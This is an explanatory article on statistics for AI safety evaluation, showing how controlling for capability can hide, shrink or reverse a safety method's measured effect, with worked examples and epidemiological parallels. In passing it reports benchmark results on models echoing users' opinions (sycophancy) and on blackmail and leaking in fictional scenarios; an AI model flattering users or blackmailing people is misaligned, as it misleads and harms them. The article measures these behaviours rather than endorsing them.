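# Adjusting for a mediator: how capability controls can erase genuine safety gains

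## What a capability control does to a safety score

A capability control holds general ability fixed when comparing how safely different models behave. Researchers use it because more capable language models tend to do better on many safety tests, so a higher raw score may reflect greater capability rather than greater safety. But the control can also hide a real safety gain. Suppose a training method improves a model's understanding of what people ask of it, and the model behaves more safely as a result. The control removes this gain along with everything else associated with capability, so the adjusted score shows no improvement.

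Suppose the safety method T is a training procedure that teaches a model to work out what users mean by ambiguous requests. Let C, the capability score, be a single number that summarizes the model's results on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and let S, the safety score, be its result on a test of safe behaviour, where higher is safer. The training raises C from 50 to 60 and S from 60 to 66. Among other models, a C that is 10 points higher goes with an S that is 6 points higher. An analyst who controls for capability therefore expects S = 66 at C = 60 and attributes none of the safety gain to the training, even though users now get safer answers than before.

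### Why researchers began to control for capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) quantified the concern behind these controls in *Safetywashing*, a term for presenting gains in capability as advances in safety. They investigated which safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) allow this.

They began with a table of results, one row for each model and one column for each of twelve capability benchmarks. Among the twelve were MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They standardised each column so that it had mean 0 and variance 1, which stops a benchmark from counting for more merely because its scores spread more widely. Then they ran a principal component analysis, a procedure that finds the direction along which the models' results differ most. That direction, the first principal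 component, amounts to a list of twelve weights. To project a model onto it, they multiplied the model's standardised scores by the weights and added up the products:

C = w₁·(score on benchmark 1) + w₂·(score on benchmark 2) + … + w₁₂·(score on benchmark 12)

The resulting score only places a model relative to the others in the same panel. The main panel held 26 chat models, which their developers had tuned to follow instructions, and scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct down to −7.56 for the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat. The first component captured 70.8% of the variance in the models' results on twelve benchmarks, so the score summarized those results fairly well but left out more than a quarter of the variation.

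For each safety benchmark they next computed what they call a capabilities correlation. They turned the metric round where necessary so that higher meant safer, ranked the models once by safety and once by capability, and took Spearman's correlation, which is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. It reaches 100% when the two orderings agree exactly and −100% when one reverses the other. As a yardstick, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. A selection of their results for chat models:

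| Benchmark | Behaviour that earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | refusing harmful requests despite prompts built to defeat refusal | −31.4% |
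| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

In 2024 results on open models such as Llama 3 70B, around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Developers have long since surpassed those models, and even at the time GPT-4o, which the researchers added in an appendix, was clearly ahead of the whole panel.

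Newer measurements show a less regular relationship between safety scores and capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, averaged standardised scores on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and compared this composite with several safety tests. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated with the composite at +0.08 across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and at +0.34 after they enlarged the panel to 41. Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios correlated with it at −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40, with wide margins of error both times. The correlation can also depend on the scoring rule. On R-Judge, where a model reads records of what an AI agent did and decides whether they were unsafe, the correlation with MMLU was +0.71 when the score counted correct verdicts on both safe and unsafe records, and +0.16 when it counted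 only those on safe records. An analyst therefore has to check whether a given safety score rises with capability in the panel being studied.

When a safety score correlates highly with capability, a developer can raise it simply by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues want safety research to deliver differential safety progress, meaning improvement beyond what general capability growth would bring anyway. Subtracting the part of a score that capability predicts is a closely related idea, but their paper does not do this. They compute correlations and recommend that designers of new safety benchmarks report them and build tests with low ones. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they also urge researchers to prioritise metrics that do not correlate highly with scale.

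They preferred better tests to adjusted scores because norms about how to use a metric are easy to ignore, whereas a well-designed test has the control built in. Early work on whether image classifiers withstand corrupted pictures proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but later work drifted away from them. They give the example of calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, correlated at 95.5% with chat models' accuracy on MMLU, because it mixes calibration error with a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Calibration error alone correlated at 20.1%.

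Other researchers do adjust for capability. Wang and colleagues advise anyone who compares safety scores to adjust for a composite measure of capability and to state what that measure omits.

### Three ways of holding capability fixed

The most familiar control puts capability into a regression as a covariate, an additional explanatory variable. The analyst records T for each model in a panel (1 if the model has had the method, 0 if not) along with C and S, and fits

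S = a + b·T + c·C + error

by choosing the a, b and c that make the squared errors as small as possible. The coefficient b then estimates how far apart in safety two models stand when one has had the method, the other has not, and both have the same capability score.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of safety across countries and languages, used accuracy on 500 MMLU-type questions as a capability control. It tested ten frontier models in ten languages. Across the 100 pairs of model and language, accuracy correlated at −0.47 with the rate at which attacks succeeded, so higher accuracy went with better resistance. The paper then removed each model's average and each language's average, leaving only whether a model resists attacks better in the languages where its accuracy is unusually high. The correlation shrank to −0.03, so the original −0.47 came almost entirely from differences between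 whole models and between whole languages. This does not show that capability is irrelevant, because removing a model's average also removes whatever its general capability contributes to its safety, along with the effect of its safety training and everything else specific to that model.

Partial correlation, the second control, adjusts both variables of interest for capability. The analyst regresses each one on capability and correlates the two sets of residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values. Wang and colleagues rank the models on both variables and on capability, regress the first two rankings on the third, and take Spearman's correlation of the residuals. Across 19 models, they found a correlation of +0.72 after this adjustment between resistance to jailbreaks and scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. They expected some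 agreement because both tests score compliance with harmful requests. They found no such link between any of the safety scores and success at a set of retail customer-service tasks, which correlated at +0.60 with the capability composite.

A residualized safety score removes capability from the outcome only. The analyst fits a line that predicts S from C across a panel of models, then subtracts the prediction from each model's actual score. In the invented example, the line is S = 30 + 0.6·C. The model's actual scores match the line's predictions of 60 before training and 66 afterwards, so its residualized score is 0 both times. Wang and colleagues use the ranked version to compare developers. After they adjusted safety ranks for capability, the developer still accounted for a good deal of the variation, with an effect size of 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks,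 where 0 would mean no difference between developers. Three models with about the same capability composite, o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 on the blackmail and leaking test. The researchers warn that none of these results is causal, partly because a composite of MMLU and GPQA measures static knowledge and may miss the ability to act as an agent.

The choice among these controls affects the answer. In their ordinary linear forms, the covariate regression and the partial correlation always give the association between T and S the same sign, and one is zero exactly when the other is. A residualized safety score can understate even the part of the method's effect that doesn't go through capability. Call that part b. If the analyst fits the line of S on C to the same panel and then compares residuals between models with and without T, the difference is b·(1 − r²),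 where r is the correlation between T and C. With b = 4 points and r = 0.5, the analyst reports 3 points. The fitted line already includes some of T's effect, because models with the method also tend to have higher capability.

### Causal diagrams and the choice of what to hold fixed

All of these controls use only the scores. The same table of T, C and S gives the same b whether developers chose to apply the method to their most capable models or the method itself raised capability, but an analyst should control for capability only in the first case. Wang and colleagues call the entanglement found in *Safetywashing* "capability confounding", a term that assumes the first case. An analyst needs knowledge from outside the table to justify that assumption.

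A causal diagram records assumptions about which variables cause which. *Regression and Causality* (Schomaker, 2020) sets out a convention in which an arrow from A to B means that A is assumed to cause B, and the absence of an arrow means that A is assumed not to cause B. A variable's role in an analysis depends on its position among the arrows.

A confounder is a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. Big fires bring out more fire engines and also do more damage:

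fire engines ← size of the fire → damage

Fires attended by more engines tend to do more damage, even though engines reduce damage, because larger fires draw more engines. Comparing fires of equal size removes this misleading association. The path from engines back to fire size and on to damage is a back-door path, meaning one that begins with an arrow into the supposed cause. Hünermund and Louw (2020) explain in *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis* that the purpose of control variables is to block such paths. They simulated 1,000 cases in which each unit of X raises Y by 1 and a hidden variable links X to another cause of Y. By their equations, a regression of Y on X alone should give about 1.33. When they controlled for one variable on the back-door path, they got 0.97, close to the true effect.

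A mediator is a variable through which the cause acts on the outcome:

glasses → clear sight → fewer mistakes at the wheel

If we compare short-sighted drivers with and without glasses, but include only those who see equally well, glasses will appear useless because the comparison holds fixed what glasses change.

A collider is a variable that two others both affect, and holding it fixed makes those two look related. Good cooking and a good location both help a restaurant to survive:

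cooking → survival ← location

Among restaurants that have lasted ten years, the ones in bad locations tend to have better cooks, even if cooking and location are unrelated among new restaurants. Schomaker describes several medical studies that concluded heavier smoking went with a lower risk of pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, after holding the week of delivery fixed. That week depends on characteristics of the mother that also relate to her smoking, and on disease of the placenta, which causes pre-eclampsia. Holding the week fixed created a spurious link between smoking and placental disease.

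If the aim is to estimate the method's total effect, meaning the whole change in S by every path when a developer applies T, the analyst should adjust for confounders but not for mediators. Schomaker also rules out adjusting for a mediator's descendants, the variables it affects in turn, and this matters for capability in particular. In the invented example, the model is safer because it understands requests better, and the capability score is only a consequence of that understanding. Adjusting for the score still removes part of the safety gain, and switching to another capability benchmark does not avoid this.

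If developers tend to apply a safety method to their strongest models, and stronger models score higher on S anyway, the diagram is T ← C → S. Capability is a confounder, and an analyst who leaves it out flatters the method. If the method improves understanding and so raises both scores, the diagram is T → C → S, and adjusting hides the gain, by an amount that depends on the strength of the two arrows. Capability can also act as a collider. Careful selection of training data, say, might raise both capability and safety without appearing anywhere in the analyst's table:

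T → C ← data quality → S

Holding C fixed then creates a correlation between the method and data quality. Among equally capable models, those without the method will tend to have had better data, so the method will look worse than it is. This happens even when the analyst wants only the direct effect, the part of the change that does not pass through capability.

Developers may pick strong models for the method, and the method may also make those models stronger. Schomaker shows that a variable measured after the treatment can block a back-door path without lying on the path from cause to outcome, so the popular rule against adjusting for any such variable is too strict. For a training procedure, it is often cleaner to adjust for capability measured before the training starts. The method cannot have affected that score, which still reflects how strong a model the developer chose. In the invented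 example, the model's capability before training is 50. The other models at 50 score 60 on safety, so the training gets credit for all six points of the safety gain.

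## Mediation: what the adjustment removes

When a safety method also raises capability, adjusting for the capability measured afterwards takes away part of the method's effect. Two short equations are enough to work out how much:

C = a·T + u

S = d·T + b·C + e

As before, T is 1 for a model that has had the method and 0 for one that has not. Now a stands for the points of capability that the method adds, b for the points of safety that each extra point of capability adds, and d for the points of safety that the method adds other than through capability. The terms u and e, which average zero, cover all other differences between models. Suppose that developers assign the method to models at random, so that u and e are unrelated to T, and suppose for now that u and e are also unrelated to each other.

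### Total, direct and indirect effects

Substituting the equation for C into the equation for S gives

S = (d + a·b)·T + b·u + e

so the method raises a model's expected safety score by d + a·b. That sum is the total effect. The direct effect is d. The indirect effect is the product a·b, because the method adds a points of capability and each of them is worth b points of safety. Adlakha and Kuo (2023), in *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER*, a primer for researchers in physics education, compare this to the chain rule in calculus, where the total derivative of y with respect to x adds the part that runs through an intermediate variable z to the partial derivative that holds z constant.

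Regressing S on T alone estimates the total effect. Regressing S on T and C together estimates only d, because the equation for S has the same form as that regression, and least squares recovers its coefficients as long as e is unrelated to T and C. Adlakha and Kuo checked this on ten million simulated cases. One variable raised the outcome directly by 0.35 standard deviations and also raised a mediator by 0.20, and each standard deviation of the mediator added 0.65 to the outcome, so the total effect was 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.48. The regression without the mediator gave 0.48, and the regression with it gave 0.35. Chance has almost no effect in a sample that large, so more data would not close the 0.13 gap.

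Suppose half the models in a panel have had the safety method, with a = 2, b = 3, d = 2 and a variance of 1 for u. Both scores are measured from the average of the models without the method, so a score can be negative. Models with the method then average 2 points higher on capability and 8 points higher on safety. Of those 8 points, 2 are direct and 6 come through capability. An analyst who adds C to the regression reports only the 2 direct points.

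The adjustment removes 6 points because it compares models with the same capability score. For example, two models might both score 1, one because the method raised its score by 2 from −1, and the other without the method. Their expected safety scores are 2 + 3 = 5 and 3, a difference of 2. The control has matched a model that started weak with one that started strong, so the comparison leaves out the method's 2-point capability gain and the 6 safety points that came with it.

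The figure of 2 correctly measures how much the method adds to safety other than by raising capability. The analyst makes an error by presenting it as the method's total effect, which is four times as large. If d is 0, models with the method are still 6 points safer on average, but the analyst reports no gain. The earlier example of training on ambiguous requests is such a case, with a = 10, b = 0.6 and d = 0.

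The same problem arises without regression. An analyst who compares models only within narrow bands of capability, or who pairs each model that uses the method with an equally capable one that does not, also holds C fixed and gets 2.

When C is only a symptom of what makes a model safer, adjusting for it removes more of the gain the more closely the test tracks that cause. Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009) worked out the amount in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*, which uses "overadjustment bias" for both this error and adjustment for the mediator itself. Suppose that the method makes a model safer only by improving its understanding of requests, and that the capability score rises by m points for each point of understanding, plus noise. If the noise in each equation has a variance of 1, then by their formula the adjusted estimate keeps a share of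 1/(1 + m²) of the total effect. With m = 1 the analyst reports half the gain, and with m = 3 a tenth.

Schisterman and colleagues also show that adjusting for a variable does not cause this problem if the variable affects the mediator but the exposure cannot affect the variable. In the running example, adjusting for capability measured before the training therefore leaves the estimate at 8.

### Why a residualized score loses more

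A residualized safety score understates even the direct effect. In the running example, the score differs by 1 between models with and without the method, which is half the direct effect d. This follows from the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh published in 1933 and Michael Lovell later extended.

According to the theorem, the coefficient on T in a regression of S on T and C can also be found in three steps. The first regresses S on C and keeps the residuals, S̃. The second regresses T on C and keeps the residuals, T̃, which are the part of T that capability does not predict. The third regresses S̃ on T̃. Economists call this procedure partialling out, and *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection* (Hünermund, Louw and Caspi, 2021) describes a version that uses machine learning to handle large numbers of control variables. The procedure requires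 residualizing both S and T, but a residualized safety score adjusts only S and then compares models by the raw T.

The size of the resulting error follows in a few lines. Residualizing the equation for S removes the term b·C and leaves

S̃ = d·T̃ + e

so a regression of S̃ on T̃ gives d. A regression of S̃ on the raw T gives instead

Cov(T, S̃)/Var(T) = d·Cov(T, T̃)/Var(T)

T is the sum of T̃ and the part of T that C predicts. These two parts are uncorrelated, so Cov(T, T̃) = Var(T̃) = (1 − r²)·Var(T), where r is the correlation between T and C. The estimate is therefore d·(1 − r²).

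In the running example, half the models have had the method, so T has a variance of 1/4. T contributes a²/4 = 1 to the variance of C, and u contributes another 1. Half of the variance in capability therefore comes from the method, so r² = 0.5 and the estimate is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

Each point of capability raises safety by 3 points, but the fitted line of S on C has a slope of 3.5 because it includes some of the method's direct effect. The analyst therefore subtracts 7 of the 8 points of safety to adjust for the 2 extra points of capability.

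The shrinkage grows with the method's effect on capability. With a = 6 and everything else unchanged, the total effect is 20 points, r² is 0.9, and the residualized score shows a gain of 0.2. The shrinkage also depends on what share of the models in the panel have had the method. If only one in ten has, r² falls to about 0.26 and the residualized gain in the original example is about 1.5 instead of 1, although the method works exactly as before. An analyst can remove this shrinkage by fitting the line only to models without the method. The slope is then 3, so the adjustment subtracts 6 points and leaves the direct effect of 2, which still omits the 6 points that came through capability.

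### When the adjustment flatters a method

Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null* that controlling for a mediator biases the estimate toward zero only when the path through the mediator pushes the outcome in the same direction as all the other paths combined. Schisterman and colleagues had written that the bias is typically toward zero, and other epidemiologists have repeated this since. If the bias were always toward zero, controls in safety research would only understate gains, which would at least be a cautious error.

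Their example is a simulated study of education and breast cancer. Better-educated women in Western Europe smoke less, and smoking raises the risk of breast cancer, so the path through smoking lowers their risk. Other paths raise it by somewhat more. In the simulation, the total effect of more education was a 2-percentage-point increase in risk. Adjusting for smoking, as studies in the field commonly do, raised the estimate to 13 points.

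The same can happen with capability. Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues studied, more capable models echoed the user's opinion more often. If that relationship is causal, raising a model's capability through training also makes it more sycophantic. If b is −3 in the running example, with a = 2 and d = 2 as before, the total effect is 2 − 6 = −4. The method makes models less safe, but an analyst who controls for capability reports an improvement of 2.

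An analyst who knows the signs of the arrows can therefore predict the direction of the error, but Smit and colleagues attach two conditions. The method must not change the effect of capability, and the effect must be expressed as a measure such as a difference or ratio of risks. Odds ratios can shift when an analyst adds any variable that predicts the outcome, even one that is not a confounder, mediator or collider. A difference in the percentage of harmful requests refused meets the second condition, but the coefficient from a logistic regression on individual refusals does not, because it is the logarithm of an odds ratio.

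### A hidden common cause of capability and safety

So far u and e have been unrelated, so nothing outside the method affects both scores except through capability. This is unlikely to hold for real developers. Some put more effort into their models than others, with cleaner data, larger teams and longer testing, and this plausibly improves capability and safety separately. Differences in effort may also partly explain why safety ranks still depended on the developer after Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability.

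Let U be this effort, which nobody has recorded, with mean 0 and variance 1:

C = 2·T + 0.6·U + v

S = 2·T + 3·C + 5·U + e

The term v has a variance of 0.64, so 0.6·U + v, which replaces u, has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Capability therefore varies exactly as much as before, but part of the variation that came from u now comes from effort. Developers still choose at random which models get the method, so effort is the same on average in both groups. The total effect is still 2 + 2 × 3 = 8, and the difference between the two groups' average safety scores is still 8.

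The regression that includes C gives −4. Suppose again that two models have a capability score of 1. The model with the method got 2 of its points from the method, so its u is −1, while the model without it has a u of +1. Effort is one ingredient of u, and expected effort rises by 0.6 for each point of u. Expected effort is therefore −0.6 with the method and +0.6 without it, a gap of 1.2. Each unit of effort is worth 5 points of safety, so this gap gives the model without the method an expected advantage of 6 points. Subtracting those 6 points from the direct effect of 2 leaves −4. The expected safety scores are 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 with the method and 3 + 3 = 6 without it.

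This is collider bias, with effort in the place that data quality held in the earlier diagram:

T → C ← U → S

C is both a mediator of the method's benefit and a collider for effort, so adjusting for it causes two errors. The adjustment removes the 6 points of benefit that come through capability, which reduces the estimate from 8 to 2. It also subtracts another 6 points for a difference in effort that exists only among models matched on capability.

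Adlakha and Kuo give a formula for the false association that controlling for a collider creates between its two causes. When the causes are unrelated and all variables are in standard deviations, the slope of the second cause on the first is −r₁r₂/(1 − r₁²), where r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the collider. Here capability has a correlation of 0.71 with the method and 0.42 with effort, so the slope is −0.6. The standard deviation of T is 0.5, so going from 0 to 1 is a change of two standard deviations and corresponds to −1.2 units of effort, the gap found above.

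The residualized score is wrong in the same direction. The line of S on C now has a slope of 5 because it also includes the benefit of effort, so the analyst subtracts 10 points from a gain of 8 and reports −2, again half the covariate-adjusted figure. Fitting the line only to models without the method does not help this time, because the slope among them is 6 and the subtraction gives 8 − 12 = −4.

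Random assignment protects the comparison of group averages, but not a comparison that holds fixed something the method has changed. A hidden cause much weaker than this one would also bias the adjusted estimate. If w is the weight of effort on safety, the adjusted effect is 2 − 1.2·w, which reaches zero at w = 1.67. At that weight, the regression shows no direct benefit even though the method has one. If effort raised capability at the expense of safety, w would be negative and the adjusted effect would be too high. At w = −5 it would be 8, which matches the true total effect only because two errors happen to cancel.

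The scores alone can't show whether hidden effort has biased the estimate. In a different world, there is no hidden effort, the method directly lowers safety by 4 points, each point of capability adds 6, and the method still raises capability by 2. The total effect there is −4 + 12 = 8, and the regression with C gives −4 for the method and 6 for capability. With enough noise in S, the two worlds produce the same means, variances and correlations, but −4 is the correct direct effect only in the second. An analyst has to decide between them on other grounds, such as knowledge of how developers build their models.

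For this reason, Hünermund and colleagues call it risky to control for a mediator even when the analyst wants only the direct effect. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Collider stratification bias II* that estimates with this bias describe no causal relationship in any population, including the one that supplied the data. In the example with hidden effort, the method does not lower any model's safety, by 4 points or by any other amount.

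### Birth weight, smoking and infant death

Epidemiologists met this problem earlier, in studies of smoking during pregnancy. Smoking lowers birth weight, and small babies die more often in their first weeks. Birth weight is an obvious variable to adjust for because it strongly predicts infant death.

Schisterman and colleagues used records of 10,035,444 live births in the United States from 1999 to 2001, excluding California, which had no smoking data. About 12% of the mothers said they had smoked before pregnancy. Overall, 219 babies in 100,000 died within 28 days. Babies of smokers died 2.49 times as often as babies of non-smokers, or 274 extra deaths per 100,000. When the researchers compared only babies of similar birth weight, the ratio fell to 2.03 and the extra deaths to 228. The adjustment removed 46 deaths per 100,000 births, about a sixth of the apparent harm of smoking.

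Neither ratio establishes how many deaths smoking causes. The ratio of 2.49 is a plain comparison of smokers and non-smokers, who differ in other ways that matter to a baby's health. Adjusting for birth weight lowers it to 2.03. Some analysts treat a variable as a confounder if including it changes the estimate. Birth weight would pass that test, and Schisterman and colleagues point out that the data would then seem to support adjusting for it. But the estimate also changes when the variable is a consequence of smoking. The researchers assume that smoking impairs fetal growth, that poor growth can kill, and that birth weight is an imperfect record of growth. Under these assumptions, the smaller ratio leaves out deaths that smoking caused.

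Jacob Yerushalmy found that low-birth-weight babies of smokers were less likely to die than low-birth-weight babies of non-smokers. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* recounts that smokers' babies died more often among those above about 3,000 grams and among all births combined. Taken at face value, the low-birth-weight result would mean that smoking protects small babies.

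A hidden common cause offers a better explanation. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele on the intuition. A baby may be small because its mother smoked, or because of something else, such as malnutrition or a birth defect. Smoking is the likely reason if the mother smoked, but if she did not, there must be another reason, and the other reasons are often far more dangerous. Comparing only small babies therefore compares those whose mothers smoked with a group that has disproportionately many birth defects. Matching on capability similarly compared models with the method to models with more effort behind them.

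The pattern seen with smoking also occurs with pre-eclampsia, which strongly raises the risk that a baby will die and often leads doctors to deliver it early. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* describes how the direct effect of pre-eclampsia comes out as protective when researchers try to separate the harm done by early delivery from the rest.

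### Which capability level to hold constant

The phrase "the gain at constant capability" has a single meaning only if the method adds the same amount of safety at every level of capability. In the linear model it does. But a method that teaches a model to weigh the consequences of an action before taking it may do more for a model that can foresee those consequences. Suppose

S = 2·T + 3·C + T·C

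and suppose the method raises capability from 0 to 2, with no other variation. Without the method the safety score is 0. With it, the score is 2 + 6 + 2 = 10, so the total effect is 10. At a fixed capability of c, however, the method adds 2 + c points, which is 2 at the lower level of capability and 4 at the higher one.

Statisticians have several names for these quantities because "constant" can mean several things. The controlled direct effect is the gain from the method when someone sets capability to the same chosen value for every model, with and without the method. James Robins, an epidemiologist and biostatistician, considered comparisons of this kind in 1986, according to the overview *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). Each capability value has its own controlled direct effect, so an analyst who reports one should state that value.

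The natural direct effect is the gain the method would produce if capability stayed where it would have been without the method. The natural indirect effect is the gain from changing only capability, from its value without the method to its value with it, while leaving the method out. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave general definitions of both in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), the online version of a 2001 paper.

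Write S(t, c) for the safety score of a model with T = t and C = c. The effects are then as follows.

| Effect | Comparison | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Total | S(1, 2) − S(0, 0) | 10 |
| Controlled direct, capability 0 | S(1, 0) − S(0, 0) | 2 |
| Controlled direct, capability 2 | S(1, 2) − S(0, 2) | 4 |
| Natural direct | S(1, 0) − S(0, 0) | 2 |
| Natural indirect, in Pearl's definition | S(0, 2) − S(0, 0) | 6 |

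The natural direct effect of 2 and Pearl's indirect effect of 6 add up to 8, which is 2 points short of the total effect of 10. The missing 2 points come from the term T·C, which contributes only when a model has both the method and the extra capability. By Pearl's theorem on how the effects combine, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of removing the method. At a capability of 2, removing the method lowers safety by 4 points, so the total effect is 6 − (−4) = 10.

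*Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (2017) includes the extra 2 points in the indirect effect. It defines the natural indirect effect as the change in the outcome when the exposure is present throughout and only the mediator changes. That is S(1, 2) − S(1, 0) = 8, which together with the natural direct effect of 2 gives the full 10. The same paper notes an alternative split, which pairs Pearl's indirect effect of 6, under the name "pure indirect effect", with a "total direct effect" of 4. Both splits are correct, but the first attributes 80% of the gain to capability and the second attributes 60%. The choice makes no difference in the linear example, where every definition gives a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of 6. Estimating any of these effects from real models also requires assumptions, including that there is no hidden common cause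 such as effort.

If an analyst leaves the T·C term out of the regression, it still gives a single number for the gain at constant capability, but the analyst hasn't chosen the capability level that number applies to. Suppose again that u has a variance of 1, and that half of the models had the method. The regression of S on T and C then gives 3, which is the gain at a capability of 1, halfway between the two groups. If 80% of the models had the method, the regression would give 2.4, and if 20% had it, 3.6, even though the method does the same thing to every model in all three cases. With the T·C term included, the estimate no longer depends on the share of models that had the method. The regression gives the gain at capability c as 2 + c, and the analyst can report it at the capability level of the models that developers plan to train with the method.

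## The Table 2 fallacy: one regression, several different effects

A regression of safety on the method and capability returns a coefficient for each. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named the mistake of reading such coefficients as the same kind of effect. In medical papers, Table 2 usually lists an adjusted association with the outcome for every variable in the regression. A study of aspirin and stroke, for instance, may adjust for age and sex and then list risk ratios for all three variables together. Readers can easily assume that the three ratios mean the same thing. But the researchers included age and sex only to get the aspirin estimate right, which does not ensure that the estimates for age and sex are right.

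### HIV, smoking and stroke

Westreich and Greenland work through a study of how HIV infection affects the risk of a stroke in the following ten years. They assume that age and smoking affect the risk of stroke and also the chance of infection, perhaps because both weaken the immune system. Smoking depends on age as well. The diagram has one long chain,

age → smoking → HIV → stroke

and three further arrows, from age to HIV, from age to stroke and from smoking to stroke. An analyst regresses the log odds of stroke (the logarithm of the probability of a stroke divided by the probability of none) on all three variables. If the diagram and the regression are correct, all three coefficients are causal effects, but they are effects of different kinds.

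| Variable | What its coefficient measures | Variables in the regression that gives its total effect |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | total effect | HIV, smoking, age |
| Smoking | direct effect, without the part that passes through HIV | smoking, age |
| Age | direct effect, without the parts that pass through smoking and HIV | age |

Smoking and age are common causes of HIV and stroke, so estimating the effect of HIV on stroke requires adjusting for both. But HIV is a mediator for smoking, so the smoking coefficient in the same regression leaves out the strokes that smoking causes through HIV. The age coefficient describes people who grow older while their smoking and HIV status stay the same. Westreich and Greenland remark that nobody could ethically or practically arrange this.

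The coefficients for smoking and age may not even be direct effects. Suppose an unrecorded variable U affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient remains correct, because U affects HIV only through smoking, which the regression holds fixed. But the smoking coefficient includes some of the effect of U. The age coefficient is wrong too, because age and U both affect smoking, and holding smoking fixed creates a correlation between age and U. The analyst can't fix this by dropping smoking from the regression, because the HIV estimate needs that adjustment.

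Hünermund and Louw show this problem in a simulation. The control variable that brought their main estimate close to the truth had a coefficient of 0.54, which matched neither its direct effect on the outcome (zero) nor its total effect (1). The total effect ran entirely through the main variable. The control's coefficient fell to −0.02 only after they added the other cause of the outcome to the regression.

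Every coefficient in such a regression is the total effect of its variable if no variable in the regression affects another and none shares a hidden cause with the outcome. For example, if a developer assigns two safety methods to models at random and independently of each other, a regression on both gives the total effect of each. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur (2023) therefore go slightly too far in *On the uses and abuses of regression models* when they conclude that no reasonable assumptions would make every coefficient the causal effect of its variable. But capability and a method that raises it do not meet these conditions.

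### How common the error is

*Confounder adjustment in observational studies investigating multiple risk factors* (Gao, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies, published between January 2018 and March 2023, that each examined at least three possible causes of cardiovascular disease, diabetes or dementia. More than 70% put all of these factors into one regression. Only ten studies (6.2%) chose a separate set of controls for each factor, as the reviewers recommend. These figures only describe how researchers adjusted, and a shared regression does no harm if readers know what each coefficient means. But these studies set out to investigate every factor in the table, so readers are strongly tempted to interpret all the coefficients the same way.

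Hünermund and Louw found that 340 of 724 papers with regressions in two management journals from 2015 to 2020 drew conclusions from the coefficients of control variables. Journal reviewers had sometimes asked Hünermund and Louw to do this in their own papers. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur checked three clinical journals for June 2022 and found some misuse of regression in 25 of the 36 papers that used it, but their count includes errors other than the Table 2 fallacy, such as adjusting for covariates without a good reason.

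### The running example as a published table

In the example with hidden effort, a published table would list −4 for the method and 6 for capability, but their total effects are 8 and 3.

The −4 came from collider bias and the loss of the mediated gain, and the 6 comes from the same hidden effort. Compare two models that have both had the method, one of which scores a point higher on capability. The extra point itself adds 3 points of safety. But the stronger model probably also has more effort behind it. As in the derivation of the −4, expected effort rises by 0.6 for each extra point of capability among models with the same T. Each unit of effort adds 5 points of safety, which makes another 3 points. Substituting the expected effort, 0.6·(C − 2·T), into the equation for safety gives both coefficients at once:

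S = 2·T + 3·C + 5·0.6·(C − 2·T) = −4·T + 6·C

A developer who took the table at face value would abandon a method that makes models 8 points safer. They might also spend money on raising capability by 2 points, expecting safety to rise by 12 points when it would rise by only 6.

Both coefficients are correct for prediction. In this example, the best prediction of a model's safety score from its capability and whether it has had the method is −4·T + 6·C. In *Generalised linear models for prognosis and intervention*, Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference between prediction and causation with D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood once the clotting system becomes active. D-dimer helps doctors predict which cancer patients will develop clots, but lowering it would not prevent clots because it does not cause them. In *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*,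 Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026) defend tables with many coefficients in exploratory work, provided that researchers describe the coefficients as associations within one model and avoid phrases such as "protective factor".

Recording effort would remove the bias from the example, but the coefficients would still differ in kind.

| Variable | Regression on method and capability | Regression on method, capability and effort | Total effect |
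|---|---|---|---|
| Method | −4 | 2 | 8 |
| Capability | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Effort | – | 5 | 6.8 |

With all three variables in the regression, only the capability coefficient is a total effect, because capability comes last in the chain before safety, as HIV does before stroke. The method's coefficient of 2 points leaves out what the method adds through capability, and effort's coefficient of 5 points leaves out the 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points that effort adds in the same way.

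In the stroke study, the hidden variable did not bias the main estimate, but here both coefficients in the two-variable regression are wrong because effort directly affects capability.

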